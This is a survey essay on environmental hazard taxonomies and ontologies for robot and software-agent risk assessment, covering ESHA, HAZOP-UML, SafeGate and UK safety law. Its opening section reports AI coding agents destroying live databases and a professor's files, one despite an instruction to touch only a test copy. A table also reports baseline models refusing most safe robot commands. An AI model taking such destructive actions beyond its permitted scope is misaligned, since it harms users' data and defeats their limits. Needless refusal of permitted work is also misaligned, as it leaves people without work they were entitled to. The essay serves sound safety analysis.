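# Taxonomies of environmental hazards as inputs to risk assessment for AI agents

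## Hazards, environments and why a classification might help

A taxonomy of environmental hazards is a set of categories for the things around a machine that could contribute to an accident. Roboticists draw up such lists because the damage a robot does depends heavily on what it hits. A robot that crosses a room too fast will knock over a chair in its path and perhaps break it, but the same movement could put a child in hospital. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) give this example in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, where they describe a safety study of a robot waiter at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The team had asked how each of the robot's tasks might fail, and found it very hard to judge how serious a failure would be until they knew what the robot might meet.

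Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) measured much the same contrast in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*. They scored two recordings of a robot arm handing an object to a person, one dangerous and one harmless, with the arm making the same movement in both. The score for the arm's speed and direction was almost identical in the two recordings, peaking at about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could not have shown which one was dangerous. The score for distance stayed high for far longer in the dangerous recording, where the person stood much closer at the start.

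The same is true of software. The command "delete everything in this folder" is routine cleanup in a scratch folder, where programs leave temporary files that nobody needs, but it can destroy a company's records if it is run in the folder that holds the customer database.

Several such cases reached the press in 2026. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In July, Antipov (2026) described in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as a test one and destroyed it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a third case, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted the files. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's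 Law Notes*, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy of the project, but a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder open onto another, led to the real files.

These are press accounts of single incidents, so they don't show how often such incidents happen. The junction case still shows that the environment is worth examining, because a feature of the file system defeated an explicit limit the developer had set.

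### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers have nearly standard terms for the parts of such stories. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the natural environment. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines it more narrowly, as physical injury or damage to health, so wiping a customer database would not count as harm. That is reasonable for a standard about industrial machines. But software agents rarely injure anyone directly, so a definition that suits them has to include damage to property, and to count data and money as property.

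A *hazard* is a condition or situation that could lead to harm, but definitions differ on whether it is a state of the system alone or a combination of the system and its surroundings. Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues (2017) compare several standard definitions in *An Ontological Interpretation of the Hazard Concept for Safety-Critical Systems*. They quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who separates the hazard from its surroundings and defines it as a state or set of conditions that produces an accident when the worst environmental conditions coincide with it. Zhou and colleagues instead include the surroundings in the hazard. Their example is a train that has run a red signal and is heading for a crossing that cars and people use. They argue that such a situation must contain an object (the train), a harmful property of that object (its kinetic energy), a potential victim, and a relation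 that exposes the victim to the threat.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to classify environments. If Zhou and colleagues are right, a hazard might consist of a customer database, an agent that can delete it, and some route by which the delete command could reach it. Neither the database nor the command would be a hazard by itself. A list of what the environment contains would then identify only possible parts of hazards, and an analyst would still have to work out which combinations are dangerous.

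*Risk* adds likelihood and severity. Katranis and colleagues use a formula from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who wrote risk as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

Here risk consists of what could go wrong (the scenario sᵢ), how likely it is (its probability pᵢ) and how bad the result would be (measured by xᵢ). ISO/IEC define risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In their definition, the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage.

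For the delete command, exposure means that the agent's login gives it access to the live database, and the hazardous event is the command running there. The chance of limiting the damage varies considerably. Antipov reports that backups restored only part of the data after the July accident. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while carrying out a request to renumber pages. The professor, William Baude of the University of Chicago, recovered everything because, as Cross explains, Dropbox kept earlier versions of the files where Claude could not reach them. A description of the agent's environment should therefore include the backups as well as the database.

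### Environments, agents, taxonomies and ontologies

The *environment* of an agent is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, or that can affect it. The last part of the definition keeps in the things an agent fails to register, such as a junction between two folders. (The standards also use the word "environment" for air, soil and water, which is a different sense.)

A *software agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools and changing things in digital systems. A chatbot that only answers questions is not a software agent, but the same model becomes one when it is given a login and permission to run commands. Its environment then includes file systems and online services, and often markets or communities where people and other agents are also active.

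A *taxonomy* is a set of categories, usually arranged as a tree. A taxonomy of files might consist of documents, databases, program code, logs and backups. An analyst can check a company's systems for each type in turn, but the list does not show how the types affect one another.

An *ontology* is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Zhou and colleagues give it three components: concepts, relations, and axioms, which are statements that always hold. A very small ontology of files might contain two axioms:

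- Every backup is a copy of some file.
- Every backup depends on some storage account.

The axiom about storage can be written for a computer as "for every b, if b is a backup, then there is an a such that a is a storage account and b depends on a." With a second axiom, that deleting a thing destroys whatever depends on it, a program can derive a warning that no list of file types would yield. An agent that can delete the storage account can also destroy the backup, and if the original file is in the same account, one command removes both.

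An ontology keeps the tree of file types as one kind of axiom, which places everything in a narrow category inside a broader one. For example, every backup is a file, and every log is a file.

### The order of a risk assessment

Risk assessment follows a fairly standard order, which ISO/IEC describe in roughly these terms. Assessors first establish what the product is for, who will use it, and how people might predictably misuse it. They then identify the hazards, work out how each could lead to harm, and estimate the risk. If the risk is intolerable, they reduce it and repeat the process, since a safeguard against one risk can create another.

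Standards agree more on the steps of risk assessment than on what to call them. In ISO's machinery standard, "risk analysis" includes finding the hazards. In ISO's *Risk management* (2009), a general standard that ISO has since revised, risk analysis begins only after identification. Readers who use both should check which meaning applies.

People who assess AI systems have adopted the same order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats identification as finding and cataloguing potential risks, either from existing taxonomies and repositories or by asking experts and stakeholders open-ended questions. The results go into a risk register, which should also record the scope, assumptions and methods behind the list. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which assessors go through every category and subcategory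 of the conditions in which a system will operate, then multiply the probability of each hazard they find by its severity to get an index.

The later steps of a risk assessment consider only the hazards found during identification. Suppose a firm will accept one destructive accident in 10,000 runs of an agent. Its assessors find four hazards, and its engineers hold each to one accident in 40,000 runs, so on paper the firm has met its target. But suppose the assessors missed a fifth hazard, a forgotten link between folders, which causes one accident in 2,000 runs. The true rate is then about six accidents in 10,000 runs, six times what the firm agreed to. Better estimates of the four listed hazards, or better safeguards against them, would not reveal the error. The missing scenario is not in the set of triplets, so nobody estimates its probability p or its consequence x.

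Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) argue in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that calculated targets for a machine's reliability hold only if the set of contributing hazards is complete. In an unbounded environment, nobody knows how many features the machine may meet. If the analysis omits a hazard, the machine will be less reliable than the law requires, and the calculation will not reveal the shortfall.

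Official definitions already allow for unrecognised hazards. ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards, and say the public tends to misunderstand it as protected from all hazards. ISO's risk management standard notes that residual risk, the risk left after treatment, can include risk that nobody has identified. *Hazard Identification and Assessment*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists failure to identify or recognise hazards among the root causes of workplace injuries.

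A safeguard built for another purpose may still limit the harm from an unlisted hazard. Dropbox presumably didn't design version history with page renumbering in mind, but the feature saved the professor's notes. Assessors can also correct a list after an accident or a near miss. But the professor was lucky, and correcting the list after an accident is too late to help whoever lost the data.

### What it would mean for a list to be complete

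The main attraction of a taxonomy is that an analyst who works through it has to ask about each category, including the dull ones, instead of listing only the hazards that come to mind. The Bristol researchers used this idea to build Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), a method that searches a robot's surroundings by category of feature.

Several taxonomies of AI risk already exist. *agent-risk* (2026) draws on 85 papers and reports about the risks of agents, and codes 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks along with 30 incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes taxonomies among its example methods for identifying risks. However, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) argues that these taxonomies mostly organize known risks and give little help with new ones that arise in a particular application. According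 to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it is also still unclear which hazardous events assessors of the most advanced AI systems should list.

Much of this work classifies types of risk or the capabilities of models, whereas the chair and the child are part of the robot's surroundings. Can analysts classify a software agent's surroundings as roboticists classify a robot's, and search them for hazards one category at a time?

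The answer depends on which of two senses of "complete" is meant. A taxonomy has *category completeness* when every possible feature of the environment falls under some category. Logic alone can secure this. For example, everything in a room either moves or doesn't, so those two categories cover all of it. An analysis has *instance completeness* when the analysts have listed every hazard present, including details such as the wet patch by the bar. Dogramadzi and colleagues hold that hazard analysis can aim to cover all the logical types of hazard but cannot guarantee all the instances, because nobody can put bounds on how long a system will run or what its environment will contain. The engineers have to supply the instances from knowledge and intuition. Similarly, Harper and Caleb-Solly want ESHA to help analysts show that they have considered every category, even where they cannot show that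 they have found every instance.

Neither sense of completeness guarantees the other, and measuring how far a list falls short is a separate problem. A taxonomy with the single category "things" is category-complete but useless, while an observant person with no taxonomy might list every hazard in a small kitchen. For an agent working in a file system, the categories "files it can change" and "files it cannot change" cover every file. A careful analyst who missed the junction leading to the real project could still put that project in the wrong category.

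## How roboticists survey an environment for hazards

The Bristol method grew out of a smaller project to extend a list of hazards. In 2011 an international committee was drafting ISO 13482, a safety standard for robots that serve, carry or physically assist people, and the draft listed hazards that many such robots would share. To find more, Dogramadzi and colleagues sketched a robot waiter that would take a drink order, fetch the drink from a bar and bring it to the customer, and set out to analyse it with a technique that engineers already used on industrial systems.

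### Guide words for failures

The technique is one of a family that uses guide words, which prompt an analyst to consider one category of feature or failure at a time. The best known is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which dates from the chemical industry of the 1970s. Analysts combine each quantity in a process, such as a temperature or a flow, with every word on a fixed list: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. For example, "flow" with "reverse" means a product running backwards through a pipe. For each combination that makes sense, the analysts ask what could cause it and what it would do.

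The Bristol team chose SHARD, a variant from the University of York whose guide words come from a survey of software failures. It has six:

- *Omission*: the system fails to provide a service when it should.
- *Commission*: it provides a service when it should not.
- *Early* and *late*: it provides the service at the wrong time.
- *Coarse*: a value is wrong and outside the legal range.
- *Subtle*: a value is wrong but within the legal range.

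The team broke the waiter's job into a tree of tasks and worked through part of the tree in six sessions between April and June 2011. The entries for picking up a drink were typical. If the arm doesn't move, the customer gets no drink and nobody is hurt. If the gripper closes too weakly, the cup slips out and spills on the bar or, later, on the floor, so the team suggested a pressure sensor independent of the controller.

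These results are useful and much like those from an analysis of any other machine, but the discussion kept moving away from the guide words and towards the room. The guide words applied to parts of the robot's design and revealed a wide range of internal errors. The only external things that came up were those already in the task description, such as the bar and the cups. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that an analysis like this could easily miss foreseeable hazards, and that manufacturers might wrongly believe they had finished because lists like SHARD and HAZOP appear complete.

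The team had also excluded parts of the environment before starting. Its design assumptions included a flat floor with no stairs, cups with lids, and a bar that drained spills. When other people analysed the same robot at a workshop that September, their worksheet included a doorstep, which the assumption of a flat floor would rule out.

More generally, failure guide words miss such hazards because a robot can do harm without failing. A complete list of the ways its functions can fail should cover every dangerous failure, since a fault inside a machine affects safety only if it changes what the machine does to the outside world. But the list would not cover a robot waiter that drives at its specified speed along its planned route and topples over a doorstep nobody mentioned, because that robot has performed every function as designed. The guide word "omission" comes closest to describing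 the problem, since the robot omitted to stop, but an analyst would only think of that if "stop at steps" were already one of the robot's functions.

### Mission and non-mission interactions

Dogramadzi and colleagues separated two kinds of encounter. A mission interaction is part of the robot's assigned task, such as handing over a cup. A *non-mission interaction* is any other encounter with the environment, such as meeting a child or a trailing cable on the way to the table. Designers can foresee encounters like these, but they don't expect any particular one to happen often. The robot still has to cope with them to stay in service without hurting anyone, and the team came to think that this might make up the great majority of what a robot has to be able to do.

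They also used the distinction to separate automatic machines from autonomous ones. A driverless train is automatic because its designers keep everything unrelated to the journey off the track, or a person supervises and deals with whatever gets through. A robot waiter or a planetary rover is autonomous because it works unsupervised in a place nobody has prepared for it. On this view, a machine's autonomy increases with the number of non-mission interactions it must handle by itself. Finding and analysing all those interactions takes a lot of work, which the team expected to become the main part of developing a robot. Some designers might therefore reasonably keep a human supervisor instead.

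What counts as part of the mission depends on how the designers write the task. If the specification includes "go round obstacles", avoiding a chair is part of the mission. The first trials also showed that analysts needed to know roughly what the robot was for before they could work out which situations it would get into. The distinction is better understood as a reminder to look beyond the specification than as a fact about the café.

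### The categories

The ESHA method classifies a robot's surroundings by abstract properties, because a list of every specific thing the robot might meet (a chair, a dog, a puddle) would never be complete. It first separates the background from objects, which have an identity and state of their own. It then divides the objects by whether they behave purposefully. The three resulting classes are environmental features (the background), obstacles and simple objects (which don't behave purposefully), and agents (which do). The examples here come from a study of a guide robot for a care home.

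| Class | Subdivision | Examples from the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas | Bedrooms, corridors, lifts, staircases |
| | Terrain surfaces | Carpet, polished tiles |
| | Terrain features | Walls, automatic doors, full-height mirrors |
| | Ambient conditions | Light, temperature, leaking gas |
| | Other features | None given |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point obstacles | Lamps, loudspeakers, cookers |
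| | Linear obstacles | Cables, doorsteps, edges of staircases |
| | Surface obstacles | Spilt water, trapdoors, thick carpets |
| | Volumetric obstacles | Bookcases, wheelchairs, balls |
| Agents | Automatic systems, other robots | Cleaning robots, semi-autonomous wheelchairs |
| | Animals | Cats, guide dogs |
| | Humans | Residents, cleaners, children |

Volumetric obstacles are further divided into those that always stay in place, those that the robot or someone else could push, and those that move without purpose, such as a rolling ball. Among agents, automatic systems perform only mission tasks, while autonomous systems also handle non-mission tasks.

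Much of the argument that the categories are complete depends on the four shapes. A point has no dimensions, a line has one, a surface two and a volume three. An object in a room can't have any other number of dimensions, so anything with a shape must fall into one of the four categories. The categories concern how the robot perceives an object, so a cable, though strictly a volume, is more like a line to a robot crossing the floor.

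The team's claim about the categories covers the environment as the robot perceives it through its sensors, but some hazards are dangerous because the sensors miss them. A robot might drive into a full-height window because it perceives no shape there. Human analysts can still put the window on the list, as in the care-home study, but they have to find it by looking at the building themselves.

Classifying obstacles by shape also gives the analyst little information about danger. The care-home study classed cookers and washing machines as point obstacles because they are sources of smells and noise, and a group studying a rescue robot classed fire the same way. The category gives analysts a reason to look for small, localised things, but they still have to know which of those things are dangerous.

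Areas, surfaces, terrain features and ambient conditions don't logically cover every possible background feature, so Dogramadzi and colleagues added "other features" to catch the rest. This makes the division complete, but only trivially. They wrote that the category gives analysts no positive guidance and only reminds them that there may be something else, and they admitted that their choice of classification was arbitrary. Many other schemes would also cover everything, so this one should be judged by whether it helps people find hazards.

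The categories also overlap. The care-home list includes water on the floor as both an ambient condition and a surface obstacle, and clutter under both surfaces and volumes. This overlap is harmless in a search for hazards, because an analyst who forgets the water under one heading may remember it under the other, but it would be a problem for anyone counting hazards by category.

### From a feature to a safety measure

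Analysts work through the three classes using a checklist of questions, with examples under each category. They fill in a worksheet row for every feature they find. The staircase in the care-home study is one such feature. The robot in that study guides elderly residents around the building. Each resident walks with a hand on top of the robot so that it can sense whether they are keeping up.

| Worksheet column | Entry for the staircase |
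|---|---|
| Object | Staircase |
| Interaction details | The robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs |
| Interaction failure type | The robot fails to notice the stairs |
| Interaction failure details | It tries to go forward, or takes the stairs for a wall |
| Consequence | It falls downstairs, damages itself or other property, or hits the user; its wheels spin on the spot and burn someone |
| Safety measures | *Inherent*: safer wheel materials, a home without stairs, a baby gate, a caution sign. *Safeguards*: a protective stop, a sensor pointing at the floor. *Instructions*: teach users that the robot cannot climb stairs |

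The "Interaction details" column describes normal operation, and the next two columns cover what could go wrong. Analysts use failure guide words again at this stage. The workshop group that studied the rescue robot used "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction", which resemble HAZOP's "no", "less" and "more". Here the analysts apply the guide words to something in the building, whereas the SHARD sessions applied them to parts of the robot.

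Some of the safety measures change the robot, such as a sensor that points at the floor, and others change the care home, such as a baby gate. Including both makes sense if a hazard is a combination of a machine and its surroundings. But the gate and the caution sign are wrongly listed as inherently safe design, which ISO defines as a change to the machine itself that works without guards or protective devices.

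The row also, surprisingly, omits the user falling, although it includes the robot falling and the robot hitting the user. A frail person with a hand on the robot is in obvious danger of falling with it if it drives over the top step. The scheme correctly put the staircase on the worksheet, and the mistake came afterwards, when someone had to imagine what could happen there.

Dogramadzi and colleagues wanted ESHA to identify hazards and suggest safety requirements, and they left estimating risk to other methods. ESHA's columns do not record probability or rate severity.

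### What the trials showed

Researchers at a workshop in Bristol in September 2011 were the first to use ESHA outside the team that invented it. A group of four applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They found many hazards, including liquid or broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall, but they needed the team's help to finish. They skipped the "interaction failure details" column because they found it hard to fill in, and they asked for clearer instructions about the order of the work. One of the workshop sessions became "a little chaotic", and the team recognised that a disorderly session could leave parts of the analysis undone.

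A second exercise at the workshop concerned a robot that would search a collapsed building for survivors. Nobody in the group had been trained in hazard analysis. They considered burning rooms and the edge of a vertical drop, and for the drop they proposed terrain scanners, hooks to grab the ground, and an explosive bolt to anchor the robot. Their notes cover background features and point, linear and surface obstacles, but stop before volumetric obstacles and agents, a category that would include the survivors and rescuers. Participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. The researchers, however, had trouble applying ESHA to search and rescue because neither they nor their supervisors knew enough about the field to judge whether they had identified the hazards.

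The care-home study was the largest of the three. A master's student carried it out in 2012, with several group sessions involving fellow students and supervisors. The resulting list of features is long and includes some imaginative entries, such as guide dogs, salty air near the coast, and children who play with the robot. But the student compiled it by brainstorming, without visiting a care home, and turned only some of the entries into worksheets. The lack of a visit is a serious limitation because the method is meant to be a survey. Dogramadzi and colleagues warned that a commercial product would need a direct survey of the building.

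The three trials can't show that ESHA finds more hazards than another method would, because no comparison group was given the same robot and the same amount of time. Nobody checked the lists against accidents or an expert's inventory either. The team expected that if the categories were unhelpful, analysts would complain that they were hard to apply. Such complaints could show that the method was clumsy but not that it was incomplete, because analysts don't know which hazards they have overlooked. The inventors left a full, in-depth application for future work, and said that it would explicitly test their claim that ESHA covers all reasonably foreseeable hazards.

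The trials do support the more limited claim that people with little or no training could use the categories, and that the categories helped them identify things outside the robot's task, such as a doorstep, that the earlier sessions on internal faults had not brought up. This is encouraging for a first attempt, but the workshop participants were also different people with different instructions, which may partly explain the difference.

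A site visit can add local detail that brainstorming lacks. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, describe a procedure that combines questionnaires, interviews and visits with photographs and video. They applied it to a small wheeled robot on a building site in Montreal. The hazards they list include workers dropping tools on the robot, workers tripping because it surprises them, and a lung infection from a fungus in the soil that the robot stirs up.

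The team then scored 20 dangers for severity, frequency, probability and the chance of avoiding harm, but did not include the fungal infection. They included dust, but only as a threat to the robot. Finding a hazard doesn't help if it drops out of the analysis before anyone decides what to do about it, which is a good reason to use a worksheet where every feature keeps its own row and reference number.

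### Hazard lists in the safety standards

Manufacturers have official lists to work from. An annex to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, has separate tables of example hazards, hazardous situations and hazardous events. A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard, so the tables separate a hot surface from the circumstances in which someone could touch it. According to *Risk Assessment Example with ISO 12100*, a PLC Academy training guide, the standard groups hazards as mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, material or substance, ergonomic, and those associated with the machine's environment.

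Eight of these nine groups concern what a machine does to people, and only the last concerns its surroundings. That is sensible for a lathe, which stays in one place in a building its owner controls, but less helpful for a robot that moves around a care home. An analyst could list a fall downstairs under mechanical hazards, but few people who read that heading would think to check for stairs.

ISO's draft revision from October 2025 adds the self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence to the clause on identifying hazards, and includes new sections on cybersecurity and remote software updates. The scope still excludes damage to property, although, according to a note, the same process can be used to assess it.

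ISO 13482, the standard that the Bristol team set out to help with, is closer to their problem because it deals with robots among the public. Its list of common hazards lets assessors set a baseline that every such robot should meet. Dogramadzi and colleagues intended ESHA to supplement this list with hazards that depend on the particular robot and place, and they hoped that later editions of the standard would call for an assessment of the environment. The final draft of a new edition, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting approval in June 2026 and covers service robots in commercial as well as personal use.

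Unlike guide words, a ready-made list names actual hazards, so an inexperienced analyst who has never heard of a crushing hazard can read about it there. Guide words are better at prompting people to find hazards peculiar to one building. A manufacturer can use both and has little reason to choose between them.

### Starting from the task

Other roboticists kept the failure guide words and improved the description they apply them to. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) combines HAZOP with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for diagrams of software and other systems. Analysts first draw what the robot and its user do together. They then list the conditions that must hold before, during and after each operation, and apply a guide word to each condition.

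One of the robots was a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients to stand up. Standing up has nine conditions, and each can be combined with six guide words, so the analyst has 54 combinations to consider. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. When the analyst combines this with the guide word "no", the robot is in the wrong place as the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall. Another condition is that the battery has enough charge. If it doesn't, the robot may stop halfway through the lift.

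For the walking frame, the analyst considered 317 deviations from the conditions and another 676 from the messages that pass between robot and patient. A separate analysis of the robot's operating modes added 215. Together, these analyses produced a list of 16 hazards. For each of the three robots in the study, the work took one analyst less than half a month.

Guiochet also compared HAZOP-UML with a conventional method, a test that ESHA lacks. Safety and robotics experts had examined the walking frame in a workshop, using a conventional preliminary hazard analysis, and had found six of the 16 hazards. HAZOP-UML identified those six and ten more, including the hazard that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is decent evidence that a systematic procedure can find hazards that a group discussion misses, but it is a single comparison by the method's own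 developer, and it can't reveal hazards that both methods overlooked.

Both may have overlooked the building. The list of 16 hazards includes no physical feature of it, such as a step or a wet floor. Dogramadzi and colleagues had similarly criticized an earlier analysis of this walking frame, which can drive itself across a room to reach a patient, for including no hazards from things unrelated to the task. The later list does include collisions with people other than the patient. But Guiochet acknowledges that the diagrams and tables do not explicitly include environmental conditions such as light level, which could change both a deviation and its consequences.

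The two approaches therefore complement each other fairly well. The Bristol team meant to merge ESHA's results with those of a conventional analysis, so that the survey would cover non-mission interactions and the failure guide words would cover the task. An analyst who found the staircase with ESHA could add "the robot is away from the stairs" to the conditions for walking, then use HAZOP-UML to examine all the ways that condition might fail.

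### Handing the search to a language model

All these methods need people to think about one robot in one setting, usually before it goes into service. Dogramadzi and colleagues expected this to become too expensive as robots took on more tasks in more places, and they suggested that advanced robots would have to identify some hazards for themselves while operating. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat similar approach for robots that take orders in ordinary language. Its system, SafeGate, uses a large language model to look for hazards in each command before the robot acts on it.

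The model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. It then fills in a matrix with three levels and four categories of hazard. At the task level it considers only the command, at the environment level it adds the scene, and at the user level it adds what is known about the person. The four categories are adapted from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100:

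- *Physical*: injury to people or damage to objects.
- *Psychological*: fear, distress, or loss of privacy or dignity.
- *Operational*: the task is beyond what the robot can safely do.
- *Consequential*: the action goes smoothly but leaves something dangerous behind, such as an object that someone could trip over.

This gives 12 cells, much as HAZOP gives a grid of quantities and guide words. The model must also report missing information instead of assuming it is harmless.

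The system then matches each hazard to a human-written template of conditions for preventing it, and fixed rules, rather than the language model, determine the response. SafeGate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. It defers to a person if crucial information is missing or if no template fits a hazard. Otherwise it accepts the command and turns the templates into conditions that the robot must satisfy while it works. Deferring when no template fits is a better use of an "other" category than ESHA's, because an unfamiliar hazard stops the robot until somebody deals with it.

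Obi and colleagues tested the system on 230 commands they had written and labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against constraints and cannot defer.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
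|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate used GPT-4o as its language model, so the first two rows compare the same model with and without the extra structure. With that structure, it accepted far more of the safe commands and still accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones. A perfect score on 100 commands is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, even if the commands were typical of real use. The researchers did not test the matrix, the templates and the fixed rules separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the improvement. Both baseline models are now old, and a newer one might do well with a single prompt.

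The results on ambiguous commands are more worrying. The benchmark treats asking for more information as the right response to these commands, but SafeGate did so in only 28.3% of cases, compared with 91.3% for plain GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues describe SafeGate's deferrals as selective but accept that they need more work. The structure that stopped the model from being too cautious seems to have removed some useful caution as well.

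The researchers also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated home. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. SELP allowed all ten scenarios in which the danger came from missing information, such as an order to bring someone a bottle with unknown contents. Because none of the scenarios were safe, a system that refused everything would also have blocked all 30. The tests on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

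These experiments score decisions without checking which hazards they were based on. SafeGate could reject a command because of a minor spill risk, fail to identify the bleach in the cup, and still receive a full score. To compare it with ESHA or HAZOP-UML, someone would have to check the 12 cells against a list of the hazards actually present.

ESHA's categories divide up the surroundings, while SafeGate's four categories divide up the hazards and treat the environment as a single level with no subdivisions. The model relies on somebody's description of the scene. If the description of a care home leaves out the staircase, the model may flag the layout as unknown, or it may accept an order to take a resident down the corridor.

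## What a formal ontology adds to a list of guide words

ESHA's categories assume that the robot's own boundary is the only one its designers can be sure of in an open-ended environment. The Bristol team therefore classified everything outside that boundary by how it would appear to the robot's sensors. In 2021, Caleb-Solly and Harper, who had helped to invent the method, still found this intuitively reasonable. But they noted that the categories had not been derived from first principles, so nobody could prove that they covered everything. This mattered because Harper and Caleb-Solly wanted developers to be able to use ESHA as evidence that they had done everything the law requires.

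### Risk reduced so far as is reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

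The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, reads this as a bias towards safety, so a measure can cost more than its benefits are worth and still be compulsory. HSE's introductory guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

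Harper and Caleb-Solly preferred this kind of argument to a calculated failure rate, partly because testing can rarely support the calculation. Regulators often demand failure rates several orders of magnitude lower than a practical test programme can demonstrate. Simulation is faster, but if an accident never occurs in a simulator, engineers can't tell whether it is rare or the simulator is too crude to produce it.

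The paper then lists what a developer would have to show: exhaustive coverage of potential hazards, a complete analysis of where and how the system will operate, an exhaustive search for safety measures, and a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. The evidence must also be independent of the people who produced it, so a developer can't defend an analysis by saying that experienced engineers worked hard on it. If a competent safety engineer could plausibly have found a hazard that the developer missed, the developer can't claim to have identified all foreseeable hazards.

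The demand for exhaustive coverage goes further than the law. HSE expects employers to consider only hazards that are "a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm", because a duty to address every hazard in a workplace would be "an excessive and largely useless burden". Whether they should plan for something foreseeable but unlikely, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be. Dogramadzi and colleagues had used the narrower legal wording in 2014, when they wrote of "all reasonably foreseeable hazards". According to *1.1 Identifying hazards*, the University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, nobody can prove that an analysis has identified every hazard correctly, so developers should show sufficient confidence instead.

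Proof that the search was exhaustive would therefore be an excellent defence, but a developer can comply with the law without it. Such proof also wouldn't settle whether the machine is safe enough. Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that a risk may still be unacceptable after a developer has done everything practicable, and they leave it to legislators to decide whether such a risk is acceptable.

### What the ontology would have to contain

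To get closer to a proof, they proposed to rebuild ESHA's categories on a formal ontology. They wanted it to cover:

- *Parts and wholes.* A staircase has steps, and the top step adjoins a landing. Philosophers call the formal theory of parts, wholes and contact mereotopology.
- *Boundaries*, including those that exist only by convention.
- *Situations and events.* A robot waiting at the top of the stairs is in a situation, and its fall is an event.
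- *Agency, causality and autonomy.* A child can decide to push the robot, whereas a ball can only roll into it.
- *Universals as well as particulars.* The ontology has to describe staircases in general as well as the one in this building, because safety properties are general.
- *Complete and disjoint types.* Everything falls under some type, and nothing falls under two types that exclude each other.

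The types are disjoint to keep the work manageable, since analysts then don't have to consider things that combine several of them. The original categories overlapped, so water on the care-home floor was both an ambient condition and an obstacle.

The ontology would have three layers. A *foundational ontology* defines the most basic kinds of things, such as objects and events. A *domain ontology* adds the general concepts of one field, such as system safety or geography. An *application ontology* adds the types needed for one kind of product, such as care robots or driverless cars.

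Harper and Caleb-Solly had hoped to use an existing ontology as the foundational layer. They considered four main candidates, but no existing ontology met all their requirements.

| Candidate | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sowa's knowledge representation ontology (2000) | Combines ideas from the philosophers Peirce and Whitehead | Blurs sets, universals and individuals; makes some types both physical and abstract |
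| Basic Formal Ontology | Formal and consistent | Covers only particulars; has a less extensive theory of parts and wholes |
| Zemach's "Four Ontologies" (1970) | Divides particulars into four complete and disjoint types | Has no universals |
| Unified Foundational Ontology, or UFO (2005) | Has the most useful features, with extensions for events, causes and agents | Some of its divisions are incomplete |

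They chose the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO) and planned to repair it. UFO divides individuals mainly into endurants and perdurants. An endurant, such as a cup, is wholly present whenever it exists, while a perdurant, such as the delivery of a drink, has earlier and later parts. The slides for *Understanding Gaps in Standards, Regulations and Training Needs for Healthcare Professionals* (Caleb-Solly, 2022) define both as persisting through time, so the instant at which a robot's wheel crosses the edge of a step is neither, although a safety analyst would want to include it.

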